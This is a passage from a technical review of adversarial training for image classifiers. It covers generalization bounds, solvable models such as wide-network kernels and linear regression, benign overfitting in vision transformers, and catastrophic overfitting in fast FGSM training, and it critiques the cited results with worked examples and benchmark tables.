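The method also prevented the late decline in robust test accuracy on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table shows AutoAttack accuracy for a wide 28-layer network on CIFAR-10, with and without extra unlabelled images.

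| Training loss and data | SGD | Moreau-envelope method |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial loss | 50.80% | 51.66% |
| Adversarial loss, extra images | 58.41% | 59.14% |
| TRADES | 51.91% | 55.23% |
| TRADES, extra images | 59.45% | 62.76% |

The researchers interpret these results as support for the two-part bound because the gains from the method and from extra data add up. But the gains from two unrelated improvements could also add up. The size of the bound may also be a poor guide to accuracy, since more data hardly changes the bound in the numerical example, but extra images raised SGD's accuracy by about 7.5 points here.

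It is also unclear whether the method works because it removes the extra term. As p approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary weight averaging, which has no comparable guarantee but, according to the 2024 paper, reaches similar robust test accuracy. In the 2022 convex analysis, averaging the weights over a run only halves the bound on the gap.

*Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks*, by Zhang, Wang and Arora, extends this line of work to two-layer networks without assumptions about the data distribution. Early stopping also controls the bound in this setting, and Moreau smoothing improves it.

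Cheng, Fu and Farnia (2024), in *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training*, studied a method that updates the weights and the perturbation at the same time, instead of completing the attack first. For a suitable exponent a between 0 and 1, which differs between the methods, their bounds have the form

standard adversarial training: (T/n)ᵃ

simultaneous updates: Tᵃ/n

If the number of steps grows in proportion to the dataset, only the second bound falls. That bound requires the norm of the loss gradient with respect to the perturbation to stay above a fixed minimum, and a smaller minimum brings the exponent closer to 1. Cheng and colleagues found that the norm stayed above roughly 0.001 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also measured a smaller gap with simultaneous updates than with standard adversarial training.

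### Bounds that depend on the training attack

The constant ν = 2εK uses only the fact that the perturbed image stays within the radius. It is therefore the same for a strong attack, a weak attack and even an arbitrary rule for changing the image. Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, replace it with a quantity that depends on the attack. Their "expansiveness" q limits how far the perturbed image moves for each unit of change in the weights. (Local dispersion, from their earlier work, measures how far it moves when the attack's starting point changes.)

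If q is finite, two runs with identical weights produce identical perturbations, so only the replaced example can start a separation. Later steps can then magnify it. For a convex loss and a constant learning rate, their argument gives

expected distance after T steps ≤ (2Lη/n) · Σ (1 + ηKq)ᵗ

where the sum runs over the training steps. Everything is now divided by n, but the sum grows exponentially. With the earlier values and Kq = 0.1, each step multiplies the separation by up to 1.001, and the bound after 10,000 steps is about 8.8. Xiao and colleagues' bound was 1.004. More than four million training examples would be needed to reduce 8.8 to 0.1. For non-convex losses, the published bound at least doubles with every step, so after 100 steps it contains a factor of about 10³⁰.

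Standard PGD raises a further problem because a tiny change in the weights can flip the sign of a gradient coordinate and reverse its step, so q can grow without bound as the weight changes get smaller. When sign-based PGD is the test attack, the paper's bound no longer falls to zero as n grows. It approaches a constant proportional to 2ε√d, where d is the number of input values and 2ε√d is about 3.5 for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

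This constant may come from the proof rather than from training. For an exact attack, the best perturbation can jump while the maximum loss changes only gradually, so the perturbed image can move a lot without a large change in robust loss.

Tian and Mao tested the role of the sign function by replacing it with tanh(γx), which approaches the sign function as γ grows. With γ = 100,000, robust test error on CIFAR-10 rose as usual after the first learning-rate cut, but with γ = 10 it did not, and the generalization gap was smaller. However, networks trained with the smoother attack remained vulnerable to sign-based PGD, even on their training images.

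The smoother attack is also weaker, so the experiment does not separate the effect of expansiveness from that of attack strength. If a gradient coordinate is 0.001, tanh with γ = 10 moves that pixel by only 1% of the usual step. Ten such steps add up to 0.2/255, far below the allowed 8/255, and small perturbations cause little robust overfitting even without smoothing. A better comparison would match the training loss that the two attacks achieve.

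### Comparing the bounds with training runs

These upper bounds can grow even when the generalization gap does not, and Tian and Mao acknowledge that such bounds may be inadequate to explain poor generalization. Measurements can show whether the gap follows the same trends as the bounds, but matching trends do not show that a bound is close to the gap.

In *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025) trained logistic regression, a convex case, on ten connected machines with ten examples each. The measured gap rose with both ε and T, as their bound predicts, but they did not calculate the bound for comparison. Their learning rate of 0.03 also appears too high for the theorem. The 200-dimensional inputs have a typical squared length of about 400, so the curvature can reach 100 and the theorem allows a rate of only about 0.01.

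Xiao and colleagues trained deep networks at a constant learning rate of 0.01 with radii from 2/255 to 10/255. Robust test accuracy fell faster at larger radii, as the bound suggests. They judged the fall to be nearly proportional to T at small radii and closer to √T at large ones. Neither the upper nor the lower bound predicts this change.

The learning rate is a harder test for the convex bound, which is ten times larger at a learning rate of 0.1 than at 0.01 after the same number of steps. Yet Xiao and colleagues saw test robustness decline at 0.01, while Wang and colleagues saw no decline at a constant learning rate of 0.1.

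The usual schedule shows the same mismatch within one run. When the learning rate varies, ηT in the bound becomes the sum of the learning rates over all steps. If we count epochs instead of steps, the first 100 at a rate of 0.1 contribute 10, the next 50 at 0.01 contribute 0.5, and the last 50 at 0.001 contribute 0.05. About 95% of the bound therefore accumulates before the first rate cut. Test robustness starts to fall just after that cut, when the bound is growing only a tenth as fast.

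Because L and K are limits for the whole run, their local values could rise after the cut without changing the constants. But ν would have to become ten times larger just to keep its term growing as fast as before. To test whether instability causes the turn, one could copy a checkpoint just before the cut and continue two runs from it, using the same batches except for one replaced image. If instability is the cause, the two runs should separate faster after the cut than they would without the cut.

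## What do exactly solvable models of adversarial training show?

An upper bound can be so far above the real gap that it shows little about what training does. In some simplified settings, researchers can calculate the course of training, or at least its outcome: very wide networks, linear models with many inputs, and small networks that learn artificial data with a known signal. The results look contradictory at first. In one model, long adversarial training ends where ordinary training would have ended, but in another, a network fits its attacked training data almost perfectly and stays robust on new data.

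### Very wide networks

Training a network on one example also changes its output on other inputs. The neural tangent kernel measures this effect. Its value Θ(x, x′) is the dot product of the gradients of the outputs at x and x′ with respect to the weights. If the output at x′ is too high by r, a small training step of size η on x′ with the squared loss changes the output at x by −ηrΘ(x, x′).

In a real network, the kernel changes as training updates the weights. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler showed in 2018 that it stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers. Training with the squared loss then follows linear equations that can be solved exactly.

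Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, extended this method to adversarial training. PGD's clipping makes the equations hard to solve, so they used an attack that follows the input gradient for a fixed time, at a speed chosen separately for each example. In their approximation, this attack simply multiplies the error on the clean example by a factor of at least 1. After training time t, the network's output is

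fₜ(x) = f₀(x) − Θ(x, X) Θ⁻¹ (I − e^(−ΘΞ(t))) (f₀(X) − Y)

Here X and Y are the training inputs and labels, f₀ is the untrained network, and Θ on its own is the matrix of kernel values between training examples. The attack appears only in the diagonal matrix Ξ(t), whose diagonal entries add up each example's factor over time. An example's entry is t without an attack and 2t if the attack always doubles that example's error.

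Suppose two training examples have labels +1 and −1. Each has a kernel value of 1 with itself and 0 with the other, and a new input has a kernel value of 0.5 with both. If the network starts at zero, ordinary training keeps its output on the new input at zero. Now suppose an attack quadruples the error on the first example and leaves the second unchanged. At t = 0.5, the network has fitted 86% of the first label but only 39% of the second, so its output on the new input is 0.24. By t = 10, it has fitted both labels and the output is back to zero.

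### Where very long training ends

Fu and Wang derive the same outcome for any number of examples when the attack is small. As Ξ(t) grows, the exponential vanishes and the network converges to the solution ordinary training would have reached. They call this degeneration and believe it is the main cause of robust overfitting. They think early stopping helps because it preserves the attack's temporary effect.

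They suggest that a large attack might prevent the collapse, but their equations seem to imply that the collapse occurs at any attack size. Let r be the vector of clean training errors and D the diagonal matrix of current factors. The errors change at the rate −ΘDr, so rᵀΘ⁻¹r falls at the rate 2rᵀDr. This rate is at least 2‖r‖² because no factor is below 1, so every training error shrinks to zero. The argument also covers attacks whose relative strengths change during training. The closed formula is not exact for such attacks, because its derivation combines exponentials of matrices that need not commute.

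The collapse depends on how Fu and Wang model the attack. Their modeled attack multiplies the network's error on a clean example, so it stops working once the network fits that example exactly. PGD from a random starting point could still find a harmful perturbation of the same example. The approximation also evaluates the weight gradients at the clean inputs, so the attack changes how strongly the network learns from each example but not which patterns it learns from.

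A constant kernel is another strong assumption. Fu and Wang cite 2022 experiments by Loo, Hasani and colleagues in which a finite network's kernel changed rapidly during adversarial training and came to encode robust features. An infinitely wide network cannot learn new features this way.

### Experiments with infinitely wide networks

Fu and Wang tested whether adjusting the matrix Ξ can make a network robust. Their method, Adv-NTK, builds an infinitely wide network from 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. It then adjusts the diagonal entries of Ξ to lower the loss under PGD on 2,000 other training images. Adjusting these entries resembles early stopping with a separate stopping time for each training label. For comparison, they trained finite networks adversarially on all 12,000 images and calculated the infinitely wide network that ordinary training would produce. The table shows robust test accuracy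 at ε = 8/255.

| Network | Finite, adversarial training | Infinitely wide, ordinary training | Infinitely wide, Adv-NTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 fully connected layers | 26.93% | 2.81% | 23.45% |
| 5 fully connected layers | 21.05% | 4.74% | 21.90% |
| 10 fully connected layers | 10.00% | 10.04% | 20.21% |
| 3 convolutional layers | 12.62% | 1.31% | 26.79% |

Adjusting Ξ clearly adds robustness. But Adv-NTK sets the entries of Ξ freely, so they need not match the values that adversarial training would produce. Adv-NTK also did not beat the best checkpoints of the finite networks. The finite network in the third row scored 10.00%, the same as guessing, so it learned nothing useful.

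The first two rows are evidence against a full collapse. After 20,000 updates, or about 213 epochs, the finite networks were still far more robust than the ordinary solution. Their robust accuracy had fallen from its peak but remained far above 3% or 5%. The comparison is imperfect because the networks differ in width, and longer training might lower robust accuracy further.

Degeneration also doesn't explain the timing of robust overfitting. In these equations, the learning rate sets only the speed of training, so cutting it tenfold would make the attack's effect fade ten times more slowly. In real runs, however, robust test accuracy starts to decline just after the cut.

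### Is the ordinary solution fragile?

Returning to the ordinary solution would do harm only if that solution were not robust. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, studied whether it is robust in wide networks trained on noisy labels to predict a number. They trained the networks without attacks and measured the largest squared error an attacker could cause by moving a new input by a distance of up to ε.

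They proved that early stopping gives the best achievable rate. With n training examples, d input values and a target function of smoothness s (roughly the number of derivatives it has), the error under attack is at most a constant times

n^(−2s/(2s+d)) + ε²

for s of at least 1. More data reduces the first term. The second remains because the target function itself can change within the attack radius.

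If training continues long enough to fit the noise, the error under attack is instead at least a constant times

σ² log(nεᵈ)

where σ² is the variance of the label noise. The product nεᵈ is proportional to the number of training examples within the attacker's reach. Each has a noisy label that the network has fitted, and the attacker can choose the worst. Among 1,000 Gaussian errors, the largest is typically a little over three standard deviations. As the data become denser, the worst error keeps growing, although only slowly.

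The two results apply to very different training times. Ignoring constants, for five inputs, a smoothness of 3 and 100 examples, the optimal stopping time is about 12, and failure is guaranteed from about 25,000. The theorems do not establish what happens between those times.

Low error on clean inputs does not prevent this failure. Hou and colleagues analyzed a kernel that adds a very narrow spike around each training example. Earlier researchers had shown that a predictor with this kernel can fit every noisy label while its error on random new inputs approaches zero. With three input variables between 0 and 1 and 1,000 examples, the spikes have a width of about 0.001 and cover about four millionths of the input space. A random input almost never lands on a spike, but an attacker who can move the input by 0.2 has about 34 spikes within reach. The error under attack therefore grows without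 limit even as the clean error approaches zero.

Hou and colleagues trained a network with 100,000 hidden units on ten noisy examples of a one-dimensional function. Its error under attack fell and then rose during training, and the final function had sharp peaks at the noisy training points. Exact calculations on two artificial datasets and one medical dataset gave similar U-shaped error curves. The curves were also U-shaped at an attack radius of zero, meaning no attack, so part of the late rise in error came from ordinary overfitting.

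### An attack as a changing ridge penalty

In adversarial training of a linear model that predicts w·x, an ℓ2 attack of size ε does the most damage by moving x parallel to w, which shifts the prediction by ε‖w‖. The largest possible error is therefore |w·x − y| + ε‖w‖. Similarly, the damage from the ℓ∞ attack in the classifier example at the start of the report depended on the sum of the absolute weights.

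Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, calculated the whole course of training for such models. With Gaussian inputs and the squared loss, half the average squared error under attack is

s²/2 + √(2/π) · εs‖w‖ + ε²‖w‖²/2

where s is the root-mean-square error on clean data. The factor √(2/π), about 0.80, is the average size of a Gaussian variable with standard deviation 1.

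Ridge regression adds an ℓ2 penalty, λ‖w‖²/2, to the clean loss. The gradient of the adversarial loss has the same form, but with a penalty and a learning rate that change during training:

λ = (ε² + √(2/π) · εs/‖w‖) / (1 + √(2/π) · ε‖w‖/s)

effective learning rate = η · (1 + √(2/π) · ε‖w‖/s)

With ε = 0.5 and ‖w‖ = 1, a clean error s of 1 gives a penalty of 0.46 and a learning rate 1.4 times its nominal value. When s has fallen to 0.1, the penalty is 0.06 and the learning rate is five times its nominal value. An attack of fixed size therefore regularizes the model less as the fit improves, but at a constant learning rate its effect does not vanish. If training converges, it ends at a ridge solution with a fixed penalty. With a final penalty of 0.1, the model keeps 91% of the true weight in a direction where the inputs have variance 1, but only 9% where they have variance 0.01.

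The attack size determines what the adversarial optimum looks like. For independent inputs with variance 1 and noiseless labels, there are three cases:

- Below ε = √(2/π), or about 0.80, the optimum is the true weight vector, as in ordinary training.
- Between 0.80 and 1.25, the optimum shrinks the true weights. At ε = 1 it halves them.
- Above √(π/2), or about 1.25, the optimum sets every weight to zero.

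These attacks are small compared with the examples. When each example has 1,000 inputs, its typical length is 32, and an attack 4% as long is enough to make any nonzero prediction too risky.

### Why no constant learning rate works

In ordinary noiseless regression, the true weights fit every example exactly, so each example's gradient is zero at the optimum. Any constant learning rate below a fixed limit then brings the weights steadily closer to that optimum. Sabelli proves that no constant rate guarantees this for adversarial training, because the largest rate that still reduces the distance to the adversarial optimum shrinks to zero as the weights approach it.

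For example, when ε is below 0.80, the model at the optimum predicts every clean example exactly, but an attack can still cause an error of ε‖w‖ on each one. Near the optimum, the gradients of individual examples remain large and cancel only on average, so steps of constant size based on one example at a time keep overshooting.

Sabelli also compares two ideal schedules. At each step, one uses the rate that most reduces the distance to the optimum, and the other uses the rate that most reduces the loss. They perform similarly when the inputs vary about equally in all directions. When the variances differ greatly, the second schedule's steps can be much too small, although a strong attack lessens the difference by raising the effective penalty. Both schedules require knowledge of the data distribution that nobody has in practice.

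These calculations become exact as the number of inputs, d, grows. The difference between a simulated run and the predicted curve shrinks almost as fast as 1/√d. In simulations of both squared-loss and logistic regression, the runs clustered more tightly around the curves as d increased.

The solvable model uses a fresh example for each update, so it has no fixed training set to memorize and no gap between training and test data. It therefore describes only optimization. It gives a sound reason to lower the learning rate and fits the jump in robust test accuracy just after the rate is cut, but it cannot produce the later decline in that accuracy.

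### Overfitting that does no harm

A network can fit its training set almost perfectly and still do well on new data, which researchers call benign overfitting. Chen, Cao and Gu proved in 2023 that this can happen in adversarial training of linear classifiers when the attack is moderate. Their proof requires a strong signal, whose length grows at least about as fast as d^(1/4), where d is the number of inputs. In 2024 Wang et al. (not the group behind ReBAT) extended the result to two-layer networks. They too found that robustness fails once the attack is too large for the signal.

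Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, proved a similar result for a simplified vision transformer. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses attention weights to decide how much each patch contributes to the answer. The artificial data resemble those in Li and Li's patch model. One of M patches contains a signal vector of length ‖μ‖ that depends on the class, and the others contain Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates. The signal-to-noise ratio is

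SNR = ‖μ‖ / (σ√d)

The outcome depends on N × SNR², where N is the number of training examples. As in Li and Li's model, more data favour the signal because examples share the signal but not the noise. With an SNR of 0.1, the product reaches 1 at 100 examples.

The attack can move each patch by up to ε in ℓ2 distance. Zhang and colleagues find three ranges, where h is the width of the attention layer and unspecified constants set the exact boundaries.

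| Attack size | Attention weights | Condition on the data | Robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about ‖μ‖/log h | Learn to favour the signal | N × SNR² above a constant | Close to zero |
| Above that, up to a fraction of ‖μ‖ | Stay nearly equal for all patches | N × SNR² at least of order 1/(target training loss) | Close to zero, after about M times as many steps |
| ‖μ‖ or more | No weights can help | None is sufficient | At least 25% for every classifier |

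With a small attack, training proceeds much as it would on clean images. A moderate attack cancels the updates that would direct attention to the signal, so the transformer behaves like a linear model. It can still become robust, but it needs more data or a clearer signal. To reach a training loss of 0.01, N × SNR² (the number of training examples times the squared signal-to-noise ratio) must be of order 100 instead of 1.

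In the ranges where training succeeds, the robust test error is at most

exp(−C · d · SNR² · (1 − ε/‖μ‖)²)

for some constant C. If ε is half of ‖μ‖, the exponent falls to a quarter of its clean value. A clean error bound of e^(−20), or about two in a billion, then becomes a robust bound of e^(−5), or 0.7%.

The "fraction of ‖μ‖" in the middle row of the table must be below 0.71, which is a stricter limit than the table implies. The signals of the two classes have equal length and are at right angles, so their midpoint is 0.71‖μ‖ from each. An attacker with that radius can make the two classes identical, as in Li and Li's simulation, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

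### Tests of the signal-to-noise condition

Zhang and colleagues trained the simplified transformer on N = 2 to 22 artificial examples, with SNR values from 0.16 to 16. When they plotted robust test accuracy against N and SNR, a curve of constant N × SNR² separated high accuracy from low. With few examples or a weak signal, the network fitted its training data, but its robustness on new data did not consistently improve.

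These runs were far outside the range the theorem covers. The proof requires d to exceed a multiple of N²h divided by the square of the target loss. For N = 22 examples, a width of h = 128 and a target loss of 0.01, this is about 600 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. The experiment used d = 1,024, so the boundary evidently appears under much weaker conditions than the proof assumes.

Similar patterns appeared on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, with several attacks and with a standard transformer. The experiments controlled the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) by scaling every image to the same length and adding Gaussian noise. This counts the whole original image as signal, including its background. The basic attack was 5% as long as this signal, but it could have removed a much larger share of the patterns that identify the class.

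### How the results fit together

The theorems of Hou and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues differ mainly in where the noise is. In the regression problem, the labels are noisy and the inputs have few dimensions, so an attacker can move a new input to a training example with a wrong label. In the transformer's data, the labels are always correct and the noise is in the inputs. Noise from different examples is nearly perpendicular in high dimensions, so memorizing it has little effect on how a new image is classified. An attacker also cannot easily reproduce the memorized noise, because at an SNR of 0.25 a noise patch is four times as long as the signal, and the attack must be shorter than the signal.

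Regression and classification also measure error differently. A tall, narrow peak adds a large squared error in regression, but in classification it matters only if it changes the sign of the score. Hao and Zhang found in 2024 that overfitting made linear and wide-network predictors less robust. Zhang and colleagues cite this result, which seems to conflict with theirs, but it also concerns regression with substantial noise.

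Fu and Wang's equations determine which solution long training reaches, but not whether that solution is robust. With noisy regression labels, a collapse back to the ordinary solution would be disastrous for robustness. With a strong signal and a small attack, it might do little harm, because in the transformer model training on attacked images stays close to training on clean ones.

Li and Li's patch model resembles the transformer model more closely but has the opposite outcome. Its attack removes most of the signal, and cubing then shrinks what remains much further, which would not happen in a linear model. The 20 examples in the earlier illustration satisfy N × SNR² > 1 but are too few to favour the signal.

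Photographs could fall on either side. Lee and Chung found that the number of unlearnable CIFAR-10 images rises steeply at larger radii, which fits a model in which small attacks leave a usable signal in most images and larger attacks do not. But nobody has measured a single signal-to-noise ratio for photographs, and the ratio probably varies widely between images.

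## Why can robustness to the training attack vanish under a stronger attack?

The models in the previous section specify the attack's behavior in advance. In real training, an attack can stop finding harmful perturbations even though a stronger attack still finds many. In catastrophic overfitting, a network trained against a one-step attack such as FGSM loses nearly all its resistance to multi-step attacks, often within one epoch.

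Robust overfitting develops over many epochs and typically lowers robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by several points, but only on new images. After catastrophic overfitting, the network still resists FGSM on new images, but its accuracy under PGD, a stronger attack, can be zero even on the training images.

### The discovery of the collapse

In *Fast is better than free* (2020), Wong, Rice and Kolter named the failure while looking for a form of adversarial training that required less compute. They trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at a radius of 8/255, varied the attack's starting point and step size, and tested each network against 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

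| Starting point of the attack | Step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Perturbation from the previous batch | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Random perturbation | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random perturbation | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random perturbation | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Each full run took about 12 minutes, compared with 69 minutes for seven-step PGD training, which reached 50.69%. The two failed runs reached 38.86% and 40.38% when stopped before the collapse. The collapse also appears in accuracy under PGD on a small batch of training images, so one can measure that to decide when to stop.

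Wong and colleagues suspected that the cause was a lack of variety in the training perturbations. Without a random start, FGSM shifts almost every coordinate by the full ε, so the network never trains on intermediate shifts. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) by running PGD training with every perturbation set to the full ±ε in each coordinate. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training, so variety of this kind is not essential.

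They argued that a random start helps by shortening the perturbation. With a step of size α from a random point, followed by clipping, the average squared change per coordinate is

α²/2 − α³/(6ε) + ε²/3

With a radius of ε = 8/255 and a step size of α = 10/255, the typical change is about 7.1/255. With α = 16/255 it is 8/255, the same as for plain FGSM, and both of these runs collapsed. Plain FGSM with a step size of 7/255 reached 45.35% robust accuracy with early stopping, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start. The random start only extended the workable radius from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero.

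### Gradient alignment

FGSM finds the worst perturbation for a linear classifier, but when the loss bends, a single large step can overshoot. Suppose the margin of an image changes along the FGSM direction as

margin = 1 − 1.5 · t(8 − t)/16

where t is the distance moved, in units of 1/255. FGSM jumps straight to t = 8, where the margin is back to 1, and the network looks safe. PGD with steps of 2/255 finds a margin of −0.125 after one step and −0.5 after two. Training on the FGSM version does nothing about the dip in the middle, because the loss at t = 8 is already low.

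Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this bending with gradient alignment, the average cosine between the input gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the radius. It equals 1 for a linear function and is near 0 when the two gradients are unrelated. In their FGSM run on CIFAR-10, the average loss under PGD stayed no more than 5% above the loss under FGSM until the collapse at around epoch 23. Then alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

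The same thing happened in a network with a single layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector, which strongly amplifies pixel noise. Setting it to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, the researchers could not identify particular filters as the cause.

GradAlign, a remedy for catastrophic overfitting, penalizes low gradient alignment. With this penalty, FGSM training stayed robust at radii up to and beyond 16/255, though training took about three times as long. It also ran for 200 epochs without catastrophic overfitting. Robust test accuracy still fell a little in runs longer than 30 epochs, which suggests that robust overfitting is a separate problem.

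Later results complicate the alignment explanation. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* that they could drop GradAlign's alignment term and keep only the random noise GradAlign adds to images. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), GradAlign itself collapsed in all three runs at 16/255.

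### A collapse in 75 batches

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Chao Pan retrained a network with plain FGSM and saved its weights every 100 batches, or about four times per epoch. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% and the cosine between the FGSM perturbation and a PGD perturbation dropped from 0.82 to zero. Checkpoints every 25 batches showed that the steep part of the fall in PGD-10 accuracy lasted only 75 batches.

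About 16% of the initially robust images lost their robustness at least 100 batches before the median image, and these tended to have small margins on clean inputs. Images lost their robustness in a similar order in a second, independently trained network (rank correlation 0.48).

Pan also saved a weight average (EMA), which kept a PGD-10 accuracy of 44–46% throughout the collapse. This made it possible to examine the straight path between the two sets of weights:

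w(a) = average weights + a · (current weights − average weights)

At each point on the path, Pan recomputed the FGSM attack and measured the training loss and robustness. On paths to collapsed weights, accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 69–77%, mostly where a was between 0.6 and 0.8. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along these paths and was no lower at the collapsed end, so the drop in robustness did not come with a better fit.

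However, the 7.5% figure understates how much the loss changes along the path. The training recipe uses label smoothing, which in its usual form sets the target probability of the correct class to 0.64 instead of 1. The lowest possible loss is then about 1.44, and predicting equal probabilities for all ten classes gives 2.30. If the loss is 1.9, a 7.5% change is 0.14, or about a sixth of the range between those two values. The loss still changes far less than robustness does.

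### Gradient masking

After the collapse, robust accuracy rose to 86% against PGD with three steps of 2/255, but the network was no longer robust to PGD-10. Someone who evaluated it only with the three-step attack would have thought training was going unusually well. This is an example of gradient masking, in which harmful perturbations exist within the radius but the gradient no longer leads a weak attack to them.

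Pan sketches how this could arise. If the weights change so that margins grow while the predicted classes stay the same, the gradient almost vanishes, as Croce and Hein described for networks with very large scores. A short attack stalls in the flat region, but a longer one can escape. FGSM perturbations also become nearly harmless, so training on them resembles training on clean images, which would explain the rise in clean accuracy.

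Masking can also lead researchers to select a checkpoint that isn't robust. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty fast training methods under one protocol, with three runs of each. One method, ELLE, penalizes curvature in the loss around each image. On CIFAR-10 it averaged 50.7% under PGD-10, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, but 32.5% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. At least one of the selected networks must therefore have looked robust under PGD-10 but failed badly under AutoAttack. For example, two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce these AutoAttack figures.

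Frequent measurement can give some warning before the collapse. In Pan's runs, the cosine between FGSM and PGD perturbations declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a signal that takes less computation, PertAlign, which compares the gradient that creates the perturbation with the gradient at the perturbed image. Training already computes almost all of this. In the curved example above, these two gradients point in opposite directions. In a CIFAR-10 run, PertAlign began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

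### Why training does not reverse the drift

If moving the weights in some direction hardly changes the training loss, the slope s of the loss in that direction is close to zero, and so is the average SGD step along it, −ηs, where η is the learning rate. Training therefore neither pushes the weights in that direction nor pulls them back, but gradient noise can still move them along it. Pan calls such directions blind and argues that the weights drift towards collapse along one.

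Pan then argues that if the drift has no steady bias, its random movements cancel in the weight average, so the average stays robust. But even a small bias undermines this argument, because it eventually outgrows the noise. Suppose noise moves the weights by 0.02 per step, forwards or backwards at random, and a steady push adds 0.001. After 100 steps, the noise has typically moved them by 0.2 and the push by 0.1. After 10,000 steps, the noise has typically moved them by 2 and the push by 10.

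Even without a bias, the cancellation is doubtful. The average of many random steps shrinks towards zero, but the weights are the sum of those steps, and averaging them doesn't remove their random drift. After T steps, the variance of the average is about a third of the variance of the weights, and both keep growing. Over a collapse of 75 batches, the EMA is protected mainly because it changes slowly, with 100 batches replacing only about 5% of it. But slowness cannot be the whole explanation, because the average never collapsed in seven of the eleven CIFAR-10 runs in the benchmark whose weights collapsed. In the other four, it collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the weights. On CIFAR-100, it eventually collapsed in all nine runs whose weights did.

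The timing of the collapse also suggests a bias in how the weights move. Plain FGSM training collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 in all three of Pan's runs, which would be surprising if noise alone moved the weights. Pan accepts that plain FGSM has a steady bias and restricts the argument to methods that suppress it. But the measurements of the flat path come from plain FGSM, so the best evidence for the drift violates one of the argument's assumptions. A slope too small to notice along the path could still move the weights over thousands of steps.

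### Resetting the weights to their average

As a proposed remedy, Pan's program measures accuracy under PGD-10 on validation images after each epoch. If accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value so far, the program replaces the current weights with their average. In healthy runs, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best value, while in the first abnormal epoch of every collapse it was at least 9.6 points below.

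The reset works alongside a one-step method that trains on clean images and adds two penalties for differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked versions, one for each image and one for the whole batch. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack. NuAT uses a similar batch penalty, and LIET removes information about the label from the one-step attack.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
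|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| Output penalties with reset | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |

Plain FGSM scores well above zero here because the benchmark keeps the best checkpoint instead of the last. Pan's method matches or beats PGD training with about half the computation. Most of that success comes from the penalties, because the reset was never triggered in the CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet runs that produced these figures.

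On CIFAR-10, two of four runs without the reset collapsed, ending at about 7.5%. All four runs with the reset enabled ended above 50%, but it triggered in only one of them. The other run that had collapsed stayed robust without triggering it. Pan notes that small changes to the program can alter which runs collapse, so this run may have survived by chance.

A closer comparison used three versions of a single run that were identical up to epoch 18. With a threshold of 8 points, the run recovered and finished at 50.61%. With a threshold of 10, the reset came one epoch later, when the average already contained more of the damaged weights, and the run finished at 7.94%. Resetting at epoch 18 without any detector gave 49.99%, so in that run, at least, the reset itself prevented the collapse.

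Resetting to the averaged weights does not help plain FGSM training, because the average also drifts towards the collapsed weights and loses robustness. Without a limit, the reset occurred 68 times in 100 epochs. With the normal limits, the final accuracy was 38.34%, about what the benchmark obtained for plain FGSM by keeping the best averaged checkpoint. Continuously pulling the weights towards the average gave a final accuracy of zero.

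### Bounding the loss

Penalties on output differences also follow from a bound on the loss. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, start from the fact that cross-entropy is a convex function of the network's scores, with a curvature of at most 1/2. If d is the change in the scores caused by the attack, then

loss under attack ≤ clean loss + d · g + ‖d‖²/4

where g is the gradient of the clean loss with respect to the scores. For two classes with scores (2, 0), the first being correct, the clean loss is 0.127. If an attack changes the scores to (1, 1), the second term is 0.238 and the third is 0.5. The bound is then 0.865, and the actual loss is 0.693.

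You and Lee trained 18-layer networks to minimize the right-hand side, with the following AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10.

| Training attack or method | Usual loss | Quadratic bound |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start | 43.34% | 38.48% |
| N-FGSM (stronger noise, no clipping) | 45.17% | 47.00% |
| GradAlign | 45.75% | 47.33% |
| PGD, ten steps | 48.33% | 49.91% |

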